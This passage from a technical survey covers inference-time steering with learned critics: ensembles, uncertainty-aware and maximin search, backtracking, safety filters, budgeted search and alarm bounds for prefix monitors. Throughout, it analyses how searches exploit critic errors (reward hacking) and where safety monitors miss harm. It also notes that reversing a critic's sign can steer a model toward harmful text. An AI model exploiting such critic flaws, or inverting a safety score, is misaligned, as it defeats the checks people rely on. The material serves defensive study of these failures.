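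Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the problem. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error variance as much as averaging 1.7 independent models, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to just under 2. The paper also bounds how much the top-scoring candidate's score overstates its quality. For K candidates and normal errors whose ensemble average has variance v, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v·ln K), plus any offset that applies equally to all responses to the prompt. With 1,000 candidates and an error standard deviation of 0.5 for each model, the bound is 1.86 for one model and 0.83 for five independent ones.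 For five models with a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.44, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 1.31.

Disagreement between models can't reveal errors they all share. If every model adds 0.3 to replies that sound confident, the scores are the same as if those replies really were 0.3 better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that an audit needs an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by all the models. Two measures with independent errors solve this problem, and the best pair would work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

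An operator can also weight the models unequally. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) calibrates the weights of an ensemble and reports less reward hacking on mathematics and questions about images. The calibration can favour models whose errors differ, but it can do little if they all make the same mistake.

### Giving uncertain prefixes a chance

A search over prefixes can also permanently discard a promising prefix if the critic underrates it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* that repeated sampling overtakes value-guided search, and then tried to make the search account for uncertainty in its rankings.

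One method uses a value model that produces a range of estimates for each prefix. The model's final layer includes ten small added components, each with a fixed random offset. Training makes the offsets cancel on prefixes like those in the training data, but they don't fully cancel on unfamiliar prefixes, so the estimates there vary more. The selection procedure, Group Thompson Sampling, draws a random combination of the components, scores all the candidates with it and keeps the highest-scoring one. It repeats this with new combinations until it has enough different candidates.

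Suppose prefix A has an average estimate of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and prefix B has an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. An ordinary search that keeps one prefix always chooses A. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, Group Thompson Sampling chooses B about 31% of the time.

The table shows coverage on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both searches generated eight next steps for each prefix they kept.

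| Solutions returned | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

At 16 solutions, the new method recovers nearly all the coverage that ordinary search lost, but it only matches repeated sampling, which generates far less text. With one solution, it is 7.6 percentage points worse than ordinary search because it sometimes skips the prefix that the critic correctly prefers. Always adding a bonus for uncertainty, a common alternative, did worse than ignoring uncertainty.

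Yu and colleagues say the method is ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where the value model itself is poor, and that a confident estimate can still be wrong. Group Thompson Sampling also gives more chances to prefixes on which the models disagree, whereas the worst-case rule used by the cautious ensembles avoids such responses. Exploring these prefixes makes sense when a reliable checker will examine the finished solutions, but it is risky when the user sees whatever the search returns and a bad reply could do harm.

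### Keeping prefixes that differ

If a critic overrates one line of reasoning, it probably overrates small variations on it too, and a beam search can fill up with them. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the prefixes for the beam as a set. Their maximin search picks the m prefixes that maximize

(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities between all pairs)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from the PRM's internal representation of each prefix. The sum includes every pair in both orders, plus each prefix's similarity with itself, which is 1. B sets the size of the penalty.

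Suppose the search keeps two of three prefixes. P and Q are near copies, with a similarity of 0.95 and scores of 0.80 and 0.79. R takes a different approach, with a score of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.10 to each of the others. Ordinary beam search keeps P and Q because they have the highest scores. With B = 0.3, maximin search values that pair at 1.59 − 0.3 × √3.9 = 1.00 and values P and R at 1.50 − 0.3 × √2.2 = 1.06, so it keeps P and R.

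If the critic's error changes smoothly between similar prefixes, and B is a valid bound on its size and unevenness, the penalty equals the largest total error the critic could make on the chosen set. The objective is then the worst-case total value, which explains the name. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the algorithm builds a set greedily and then tries swaps. In practice, the researchers set B from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution, which they call a heuristic.

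Joo and Klabjan tested two small language models with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM on four sets of mathematics problems, each at two search budgets. Maximin search had the best accuracy in 14 of the 16 settings, including four ties, and increased running time by only 0.27% at the smaller budget. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but the accuracies in their results table give smaller averages, from 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget. Most of the improvement comes from AIME sets of only 30 problems, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% means about one more problem solved. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points.

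In a separate test on 100 problems, the researchers added random noise to the PRM's scores. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This is good evidence that maximin search resists random errors, but the noise was independent for each score, so the test doesn't cover the smooth, shared errors that the theory addresses. Keeping a variety of prefixes also helps only if a later step can identify the good one. If the same critic picks the final answer, the search may keep R at every step and still not return it.

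### A walk that can go back

The token-level methods described earlier can't remove a token once they have written it. VGB, the backtracking method of Rohatgi and colleagues, can. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of possible responses. At each prefix, it gives a weight to every possible move:

- adding a token: P(token | prefix) × V̂(prefix + token)
- deleting the last token: V̂(prefix)

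The algorithm then chooses a move with probability proportional to its weight. Half the time it stays where it is instead, which makes the walk settle into a stable long-run pattern. The weights for adding a token are the same as in FUDGE's multiplication rule, so the only real change is the option to delete.

In the earlier example of strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, *c* is forbidden and the critic overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. From a prefix ending in *b*, the walk adds *a* 26.8% of the time, adds *b* 24.4% of the time, and deletes the last letter 48.8% of the time. From a prefix ending in *a*, it deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time. The critic's error makes the walk add *a* too often, but also delete it more often.

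The two effects cancel exactly. Picture each possible move as a link between a prefix and the same prefix with one more token, and give the link the weight

π₀(longer prefix) × V̂(longer prefix)

where π₀ is the base model's probability of writing the whole prefix. The rule chooses among the links at each prefix in proportion to these weights, whichever direction the walk takes. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, back to its last unfinished prefix, and the weight of that link is the response's base-model probability times its final score. If the final score is exact, the finished responses therefore appear in the right proportions. Errors on unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes and how much time it spends on unfinished text.

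The guarantee requires each intermediate estimate to be within a fixed factor of the true value. For a response of H tokens, the walk needs roughly H² moves to settle. It may end on an unfinished prefix and have to be repeated, which brings the total to about H³ moves, or H² with a refinement. Ignoring constants, H² is a million moves for a 1,000-token response, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. If each move adds or removes a reasoning step instead of a token, H² is about 2,500 moves for a 50-step solution.

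The guarantee is weaker when the final score is also learned, or when the estimates are accurate only on average. With enough moves, VGB still gives most responses from the ideal distribution a reasonable chance of appearing, but their proportions may be wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that several more familiar conditions, including a limit on the additive error of the value estimates, aren't enough for any efficient algorithm. Good average accuracy in training therefore doesn't show that the guarantee applies.

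In tests with language models, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at its first finished response to save time, which they note can bias the output. On a bracket-matching task, no setting of the blockwise methods they tried was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB produced a spread of test lengths closer to the ideal than token-by-token sampling did (an error of 70 against 92), but two other measures differed little. For sentences without the letter "e", a GPT-4o-mini judge found VGB's output more coherent. All of these tasks had a definite check at the end.

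### When every score has the same bias

The table compares the methods. The last column concerns a systematic error, such as a critic that always overrates confident wording.

| Method | Error it handles best | What it needs | Main cost | Effect on a systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, with HedgeTune | Misleading scores near the top | True rewards for a sample | Labelling, plus n responses | Reduces it if the labels reveal it |
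| Inference-time pessimism | Large errors on rare responses | A good choice of β | Often thousands of responses | Limits it if the flaw is rare |
| Reward-model ensemble | Errors that differ between models | Several varied models | One scoring pass per model | None if every model shares it |
| Uncertainty-aware search | Poor estimates on unfamiliar prefixes | A modified value model | Very little per score | None if the critic is confident |
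| Maximin search | Similar prefixes overrated together | A measure of similarity | Very little | Keeps alternatives, but can't identify the good one |
| VGB | Errors on unfinished prefixes | An exact final score | About H² to H³ moves | Corrects it midway, but not in the final score |

Suppose 10% of the base model's replies are unsafe but sound confident, and the critic scores each of them 1 point too high, while all replies would otherwise score the same. Soft best-of-n with many candidates then returns an unsafe reply 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 5. VGB with the same learned score and tilt would settle on the same percentages, because it samples accurately from the distribution defined by the biased score. Averaging the scores of five critics with the same bias would not change these percentages, and the critics' agreement could make the score look trustworthy.

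Systematic errors matter most for safety because they don't average out. They are also easier to exploit, since a phrase that gets an inflated score from the critic once is likely to get one again. Reducing λ or increasing β limits the damage but loses some of the benefit where the critic is right. Correcting the errors requires information from outside the critic, such as a program's tests or human labels. An operator with a limited labelling budget should spend much of it on replies that the search returns, because a random sample from the base model contains few such high-scoring replies.

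## Steering toward safe text with a learned safety critic

The text that a safety critic overrates is harmful text that looks harmless, and a search for high scores tends to find it. A critic that underrates harmless replies makes the model less useful. A safety critic can also reward empty or garbled replies, because they harm nobody. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, when it was steered using ARGS and a learned cost model that scores harm. The share of replies within the paper's safety limit rose from 29% to 82%, but the average helpfulness score fell from 6.15 to 0.19. Most of the replies were very short, and the published examples barely make sense.

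Anyone who controls decoding can also reverse the sign of the critic's score and steer the model toward harmful text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) points out this dual use for a related method that changes a model's internal activations.

### When the score leaves safety out

Many critics measure only helpfulness or correctness. Their effect on safety depends on whether harmful candidates tend to score higher or lower than harmless ones. Suppose 10% of a coding model's attempts at a task are harmful, perhaps because they disable a security check. If harmful attempts pass the tests 90% of the time and harmless ones pass 30% of the time, then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25% of passing attempts are harmful. Selecting a passing solution makes harm two and a half times as common, even though the tests measure correctness perfectly.

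*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects coding tasks of this kind, each with one test for correctness and another for harm. An automated procedure rewrote the task instructions without changing the correctness tests, and found 1,046 verified cases in which an agent could succeed at the task and still do harm. Because the procedure searched for such cases, the number doesn't show how common they are in ordinary work.

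For chat, Ji and colleagues ran ARGS with a helpfulness score alone. On Alpaca-7B, the average score rose from 6.15 to 6.74, and the share of safe replies fell from 29.5% to 28.2%. On Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training, the score rose from 5.83 to 6.72 and the safe share from 75.9% to 78.5%. Steering for helpfulness therefore had little effect on safety. But it raised the score by only about half a standard deviation, and a stronger search might have a larger effect.

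Results from agents are similar. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) steered three language models by an estimate of task value in a grid world and a simulated web shop. All three achieved better outcomes, but they didn't consistently take fewer invalid actions. Invalid actions aren't necessarily harmful, but the result shows that steering can improve a task score without fixing a problem the score doesn't measure. Training can also make a model less safe. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine issued queries that were less safe throughout than those of the instruction-tuned version. A Llama model's queries were less safe only for the first few.

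### Blocking tokens below a threshold

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, uses a critic trained to estimate V, here the probability of a safe ending. The filter forbids every token that would bring the value below a threshold c and keeps the others in their original proportions:

π_c(token | prefix) = π₀(token | prefix) / Z if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here π₀ is the base model's probability and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any that avoids the forbidden tokens.

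In the sleeping-tablet example, the base model gives "take", "ask" and "never" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.85. With c = 0.75, the filter removes "take", which leaves "ask" with probability 0.75 and "never" with 0.25. If the base model then finishes the reply without further filtering, the probability of a safe ending rises from 0.715 to 0.89. With c = 0.5, the filter changes nothing, whereas an exponential tilt would still reweight all three tokens.

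The program samples one token from the base model and keeps it if the critic's estimate reaches c. Otherwise it samples up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. This way, it doesn't need to score the whole vocabulary.

With true values, the filter can't make the model less safe. A prefix's value is an average of the values after each possible next token, and removing the lowest ones can't reduce that average. Einbinder and colleagues apply this step backwards from the last token to the first to prove that the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to end safely from every prefix it reaches. They also prove that this probability never drops below c once the filter has accepted a token.

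The definitions imply the stronger result that exact values would make every response safe, provided some first token passes the filter. After the last token, the value is the final score, 1 or 0, so any threshold c above 0 blocks a token that would complete an unsafe response. The filter also can't run out of allowed tokens partway, because a prefix's value is an average over its possible next tokens, and if that average is at least c, at least one token's value must be too. A higher threshold would only make the filter act sooner, which gives the model more room to change direction naturally. These guarantees don't hold for a learned critic, which can remove a good token and keep a bad one.

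### Errors near the threshold

The filter uses each estimate only to decide whether a token passes. In the example with c = 0.75, the critic could be wrong by up to 0.1 about every token without changing any token's probability. Under a tilt with λ = 10, errors of that size could shift up to 46% of the probability from some tokens to others.

The position of the threshold matters, though. With c = 0.65, overrating "take" by 0.05 lets it back in and moves 60% of the probability at once. If no estimate is wrong by more than η, the largest possible shift is

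max{ M₊ / Z , M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋) }

M₊ is the base model's total probability of tokens that pass the threshold c by less than η, and M₋ is its total probability of tokens that miss it by η or less. At c = 0.65 and η = 0.1, Z is 0.4, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 0.6, which gives 0.6. The filter is therefore less sensitive than a strong tilt only if few of the likely tokens have values near c.

That condition is plausible when one token decides the outcome, such as the first word of a refusal, but less so when a reply becomes harmful gradually. In that case, the candidate tokens' values stay close to the prefix's value, so most are near c just when the filter starts to matter.

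Einbinder and colleagues also compare the true value of the tokens each method selects. They assume an unfavourable error that lowers every value above c by η and raises every value below c by η. The average true value of the filter's tokens then exceeds that of the tilt's by at least 2η(1 − M − P), where M is the probability that the filter selects a token whose true value is below c, and P is the probability that the tilt selects one whose true value is above c.

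They checked this in simulations with 50 tokens. When the tokens were equally likely, their values were evenly spread from 0 to 1 and c was 0.65, the filter led by 0.17 for η = 0.05 and by 0.11 for η = 0.20. Most of this lead comes from the filter's stricter rule rather than from robustness, since the filter would lead by about 0.18 with no errors. The filter requires every token to reach c, while the tilt in this comparison requires only the average to do so. The stricter rule also moves the output further from the base model, by 1.02 nats compared with about 0.13 for the tilt. When the base model's probability was concentrated near the threshold, an error of 0.1 made the filter select a token below the threshold 86% of the time.

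### Safer replies and needless changes

The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on prompts from the HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. The critic was a three-layer network that took the base model's hidden state as input. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 responses to each. They compared the filter with ordinary sampling, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which accepts or rejects sampled tokens to approximate the tilt. All the steering methods used the same critic.

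The filter best combined safety with similarity to the base model's replies. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was comparable to or better than the other methods' on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The table shows the filter's results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's replies were harmless. The first column is the share of safe replies the operator allows the filter to disturb, and this share determines c.

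| Safe replies it may disturb | Replies unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Replies that needed the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

At the 5% setting, the filter changed about a sixth of the replies without any measurable gain in safety. At 45%, it changed 56 of every 100 replies and raised the number of harmless replies by about 9 or 10 per 100. Most of the changed replies had been safe already. Replacing a safe reply would matter little if the new text were just as good, but every change risks losing something the safety score doesn't measure.

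Helpfulness fell by 8 percentage points between the mildest and strongest settings. This overstates the loss to ordinary users, because the judge is instructed to rate compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Correctly preventing the model from explaining a crime would therefore lower the score.

At the strongest setting, two thirds of replies reached a point where none of the 40 sampled tokens met the safety threshold. The program then continued with a token below the threshold, so the reply no longer had a guaranteed minimum level of safety. Stopping or refusing there would be safer but would end more harmless replies. Einbinder and colleagues advise against this setting because it preserves so little of the base model's behaviour. On BeaverTails, the fallback was much rarer, at 7.5%.

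Filtering made some safe replies unsafe. When a user asked about making a petrol bomb, the base model declined and suggested legal hobbies. The filtered reply began with a similar warning but went on to describe the device. The critic also missed many unsafe replies early on. With its scores averaged over the first quarter of each response and a cutoff of 0.5, it flagged only 53% of the unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 70% on HH-RLHF.

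The same judge, a Llama 3.1 8B model, labelled the training data and scored the results. It agreed with the researchers on 256 of 280 examples (91%). If the judge consistently misses some kind of harm, the critic and the evaluation will probably both miss it too.

Einbinder and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to the critic's estimates. The filter produced more harmless replies than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran Controlled Decoding with λ = 0.2, so even a token certain to end safely becomes only 22% more probable relative to one certain to end harmfully. A tilt this weak hardly depends on the critic's accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise as large as the estimates' own variation within a response reduced the filter's share of harmless replies from 93.5% to 85.0%, while Controlled Decoding's share rose from 79.5% to 82.5%. The noise was independent,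 so the test doesn't cover systematic errors.

### Limiting average harm

A filter on safety alone doesn't look for the most helpful reply. Another approach is to steer by helpfulness and safety together. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the score

r(response) − λ · c(response)

where r is a learned helpfulness reward and c a learned cost that rises with harm. (This c is not the filter's threshold, and λ is the price of harm rather than the strength of a tilt.) Suppose one reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. With λ = 0.3, the first wins by 2.4 to 2. With λ = 1, the second wins by 2 to 1.

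Developers often set λ by hand, but Chittepu and colleagues choose it using a small set of calibration prompts. The expected cost under the ideal tilted distribution never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the value at which that cost meets a chosen limit. Their theory covers choosing among complete responses. They describe using the same λ for token-level steering as a heuristic, because the exact next-token rule would require summing over all possible continuations.

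The limit applies to the average cost, so many very safe replies can offset a dangerous one. If 99 replies each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0. The limit also depends on the cost model being right and on the calibration prompts resembling users' prompts.

Ji and colleagues found that penalties of this kind left many replies over their safety limit. On Alpaca-7B, choosing the best of 500 replies with λ = 10 reduced the average cost from 1.33 to −1.44, but only 54% of replies stayed within the limit. The average cost and the limit may not be on the same scale, since the limit applies to costs added up along a response.

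### A safety budget for each response

InferenceGuard, the method that Ji and colleagues propose, gives each response its own budget. After each token, the program subtracts the token's safety cost from the remaining budget z and divides by a discount factor γ:

z(next) = (z − safety cost) / γ

With γ = 1 and successive costs of 2, 5 and 4, a budget of 10 falls to 8, then 3, then −1. In the theory, a response incurs an infinite penalty once its budget reaches zero or less, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. The search's state includes both the text and the remaining budget. Including the budget saves the critic from having to infer it, though in principle it adds no information because the program calculates it from the text.

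The critic works in latent space, reading the base model's internal state instead of the words. It has about 0.7 billion parameters and predicts whether any budget will remain at the end and how helpful the finished response will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled responses to each training prompt. The search generates 128 blocks of 32 tokens and keeps the 32 best. It heavily penalizes a block if the critic puts the probability of finishing within budget at 0.5 or less. If no block looks safe, the program tries again, avoiding the tokens it has just sampled at the same positions.

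The table compares the share of responses that finished within budget on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Best-of-200 with the budget | 60.1% | 97.8% |
| Beam search with the budget, 128 candidates | 58.9% | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.0% | 100% |

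On Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard with the critic took 71 seconds per response, compared with about 1 second for the base model. The critic added about 3 percentage points, but most of the gain over ordinary beam search came without it.

Other experiments with step-by-step search for safety have had less success. In *Saffron-1* (2025), with a budget of around 90 trillion operations, about half of the attempts to get harmful output succeeded against best-of-n, compared with about 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. The paper attributes the difference to calling a safety PRM at every step, which leaves less computation for generating alternatives. *STAIR* (2025) trains a safety PRM on search trees and uses it for both best-of-n and beam search.

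### What "almost surely" depends on

Ji and colleagues prove that their ideal policy produces safe responses almost surely, meaning with probability 1. If an unsafe response had any positive probability, its infinite penalty would make the policy's expected cost infinite. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore assigns unsafe responses probability 0.

The theorem assumes that some policy can keep responses within budget for every prompt and that the search finds the optimal policy. In practice, the program uses a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of samples, and it returns a response even if every candidate fails. On Alpaca-7B, 9% of responses still exceeded the budget. On Beaver-7B-v3, none did, but zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,100 even if all 3,400 test prompts were used.

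Another assumption is that safety costs are never negative, so a response can't regain budget it has used. The average costs that Ji and colleagues report are often below zero, so the assumption can hold only if the program replaces negative token costs with zero.

A faulty critic may discard safe prefixes or keep dangerous ones, but the search checks each finished response against the actual budget, so it can still reject any that exceed it. The main loss is that fewer safe candidates may remain. Nothing later in the process corrects a faulty cost model, however, because "safe" in the theorem means only that the learned costs stay within budget. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and measure the results. The 91% and 100% figures therefore measure how well the search satisfied the cost model, and a separate judge might find harm that the cost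 model missed.

### More candidates, more hidden violations

Choosing the most useful candidate from those that pass a safety check can magnify the check's mistakes. Suppose 2% of candidates are unsafe but pass the check, and these always score highest on usefulness because they take shortcuts. The best of 5 candidates is then unsafe 10% of the time, and the best of 75 is unsafe 78% of the time. Value-filtered decoding avoids this because it takes the first token that passes instead of the highest-scoring one. Sampling 10, 20, 40 or 80 candidate tokens made no clear difference to its harmlessness.

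*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated robots. A model that turns images and instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A verifier simulated each one and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The researchers added errors to the verifier's simulation, either in the positions of objects or in how strongly the arm responds. These errors affected only the scores, so they could compare the scores with what the actions really did. They tested 60 task cases, with ten runs for each setting.

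Averaged over all cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still reduced the share of runs with a safety violation, from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with a perfect one. The verifiers' errors therefore removed about four fifths of the possible improvement. On some tasks, more candidates made violations much more common. In one that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 4 runs in 10 with 5 candidates to 8 in 10 with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and ten runs per setting is a small sample.

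The researchers then tried a stricter rule that picks the action with the most progress among those with no predicted violation. With position errors, this rule selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. The verifier had predicted that all of these actions were safe, so no rule based on its predictions alone could have excluded them. Overall violations in the main experiment still fell slightly, presumably because having more candidates also helps the verifier avoid the dangers it does detect.

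Khattar and colleagues found that sampling among high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the top one, helped in some settings. It reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly. Adjusting the weights of safety and progress made both safety and task completion worse in that setting, though it helped in some others.

### When exploring a branch has real effects

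The robot verifier tested actions in simulation and carried out only the chosen one. An agent working on live websites may have to perform an action to see its result. A text search that discards a bad branch wastes only some computation, but deleting a file or placing an order has consequences even if the search later abandons that branch.

Suppose 1% of branches include a harmful action that the agent can't undo. An agent that follows one branch causes harm 1% of the time. If it explores 20 independent branches before choosing, it causes harm about 18% of the time, even if the branch it chooses is always safe. A critic that scores only the final result would miss this harm.

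*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) handles backtracking in test environments by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led to the earlier state. Agents usually can't reset a real website, so the paper concludes that deployed agents must search only among actions they can undo, and suggests building this restriction into the value function. The critic would then have to recognize a dangerous action before the agent takes it, and a mistake would have an immediate effect.

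*WebOperator* (2025) uses more direct signs to identify destructive actions. It treats buttons with labels like "back" or "refresh" as harmless, and web requests that create, change or delete server data as a strong sign of a destructive action. These signs are imperfect, since a button's label may not match what it does. After a destructive action, the program discards all earlier states, because those pages may no longer exist in the same form, and restarts the search from the current page. The agent then can't return to a branch from before the action.

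## What a falling value estimate can and cannot signal

A filter responds to a low value estimate by choosing another token. A prefix monitor checks the response as the model writes it and raises an alarm if harm looks likely. The monitor's designer has to decide how far the estimate must fall before the alarm sounds, and needs to know how often that rule will interrupt a harmless response. Probability theory gives precise answers for the true value. Those answers apply only partly to a learned estimate, and they can fail when the same critic also steers the text.

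### A fair game

As before, V is the chance of a safe ending if the base model continues from the current prefix. Because of the averaging property of true values, the expected next value equals the present one:

E[ V(prefix + next token) | prefix ] = V(prefix)

A process with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. In the earlier example, the value rises from 0.75 to 0.9 with probability 0.7 and falls to 0.4 with probability 0.3, so the expected change is zero.

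Nobody can therefore predict a fall in the true value. If the prefix gave any reason to expect one, the value would already be lower. A fall means the newest tokens are more typical of unsafe responses than of safe ones. In the example, 84% of the responses that will end safely move up to 0.9, compared with 28% of those that won't. The average next value is 0.82 for the safe responses and 0.54 for the unsafe ones. The value tends to drift down in unsafe responses, but an observer can't use that drift to forecast the next change without knowing how the response will end.

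Earlier values don't help predict whether a response will end safely once the current value is known. A response with a value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of ending safely, whether its value fell from 0.95 or rose from 0.3.

### Level, drop and decline

A monitor could sound an alarm when the value estimate is low, when it drops suddenly or after it declines slowly. The table applies one rule of each kind to four paths of the true value.

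| Path of the true value | Level: below 0.2 | Drop: at least 0.3 in one step | Decline: at least 0.3 within ten steps | Chance of a safe ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.60 in one step | no | alarm | alarm | 60% |
| 0.95 to 0.60 in seven equal steps | no | no | alarm | 60% |
| 0.45 to 0.15 in one step | alarm | alarm | alarm | 15% |
| 0.25 to 0.18 in one step | alarm | no | no | 18% |

If the values are exact, the level alarm is the right rule for deciding whether to stop a response, because it depends only on the chance of a safe ending. The other two rules stop responses that will probably end safely and fail to stop one that probably won't. A drop in value can still show a reviewer, or a program that rewrites text, where the trouble began.

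A slow decline in the true value is no worse a sign than a sudden fall to the same level. The Doob decomposition, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* also explains, splits a process into unpredictable changes and a predictable trend, and the true value has no trend because it is a martingale. Ten small falls in a row are therefore no reason to expect a further decline. If a critic's scores on unsteered responses tend to keep falling once they start, the scores don't match the true values, perhaps because the critic reacts too slowly.

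Developers can test for this without labels by checking whether the present score predicts the next change. *Martingale Score* (He, 2025) used regression to run this kind of check on the beliefs that language models state while reasoning, and found that a model's current belief often predicted how the belief would change. Those beliefs concerned forecasts, value questions and paper reviews, so the result doesn't show how safety critics behave.

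### A bound on false alarms

Einbinder and colleagues derived a limit on how often a level alarm interrupts a response that would have ended safely. Let p be the value at the prompt, before the model has written anything, and c the alarm level. The odds of an unsafe ending are (1 − V)/V. Dividing them by the odds at the prompt gives

S = [ (1 − V)/V ] · [ p/(1 − p) ]

S starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the text so far among responses that end unsafely, divided by its probability among responses that end safely. Each new token multiplies S by the same kind of ratio for that token:

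P(token | prefix, unsafe ending) / P(token | prefix, safe ending)

Among responses that end safely, this ratio averages 1, because weighting it by P(token | prefix, safe ending) cancels the denominator and leaves probabilities that sum to 1. S is therefore a martingale among safe responses. In the example, the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1/3. Among safe responses, they move to 1/9 with probability 0.84 or to 3/2 with probability 0.16, so their average remains 1/3.

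Ville's inequality says that if a martingale starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. *SCARCE* (2026) proves this by stopping the process when it first reaches k. A player who starts a fair game with one coin and quits on reaching k coins still has one coin on average. If the player reaches k with probability q, those wins contribute at least q·k to the average, so q can't exceed 1/k.

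The value V is below c exactly when S is above [(1 − c)/c] · [p/(1 − p)]. Using this as k gives

P(V ever falls below c | safe ending) ≤ [ c/(1 − c) ] · [ (1 − p)/p ]

If a prompt has a 95% chance of a safe response and the alarm triggers when the value falls to 0.2, the bound is 0.25 × 0.0526, so at most 1.3% of safe responses trigger the alarm. Of 10,000 responses, 9,500 are safe, and at most 125 of these trigger it. All 500 unsafe responses eventually trigger it, because their value ends at zero. There are therefore at most 625 alarms, and at least 80% of them are for unsafe responses.

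We can get the same answer by counting, without Ville's inequality. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a safe ending is below 0.2, so at least 80% of alarms must be right. Since 500 alarms are right, there can be at most 625 in total.

For a mixture of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average (1 − p)/p over the safe responses. This average equals the overall number of unsafe responses per safe one, so an operator needs only the overall safety rate to calculate the limit on false alarms. If 84% of responses are safe, an alarm that goes off when the value estimate falls to 0.2 interrupts at most 4.8% of the safe ones. These interruptions can be spread very unevenly across prompts, however. For a sensitive question with a 50% chance of a safe response, the limit is 25%.

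### How early the alarm comes

The bound gives no information about when the alarm sounds. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses end with a dangerous instruction, and nothing before the last sentence distinguishes them from the rest. The true value stays at 0.95 until that sentence and then goes to 0 or 1. The alarm sounds for every unsafe response and no safe one, but only after the harmful text has appeared. With another model, the value might fall below 0.2 after the first sentence of every response that turns out unsafe. The same bound applies to both models, but only the second model's alarm leaves time to intervene.

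A better monitor couldn't give an earlier warning in the first case, because the true value already accounts for everything in the prefix. Reading the model's internal activations doesn't remove this limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the model calculates its activations from the text, so they hold no information that an ideal reader of the same text would lack. They may still make a good forecast easier to learn.

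Raising the alarm level c from 0.2 to 0.5 never delays the alarm on the example prompt and may make it sound earlier. But it also raises the limit on false alarms from 1.3% to 5.3% of safe responses, and as few as half of the alarms may be correct.

### Replacing the true value with an estimate

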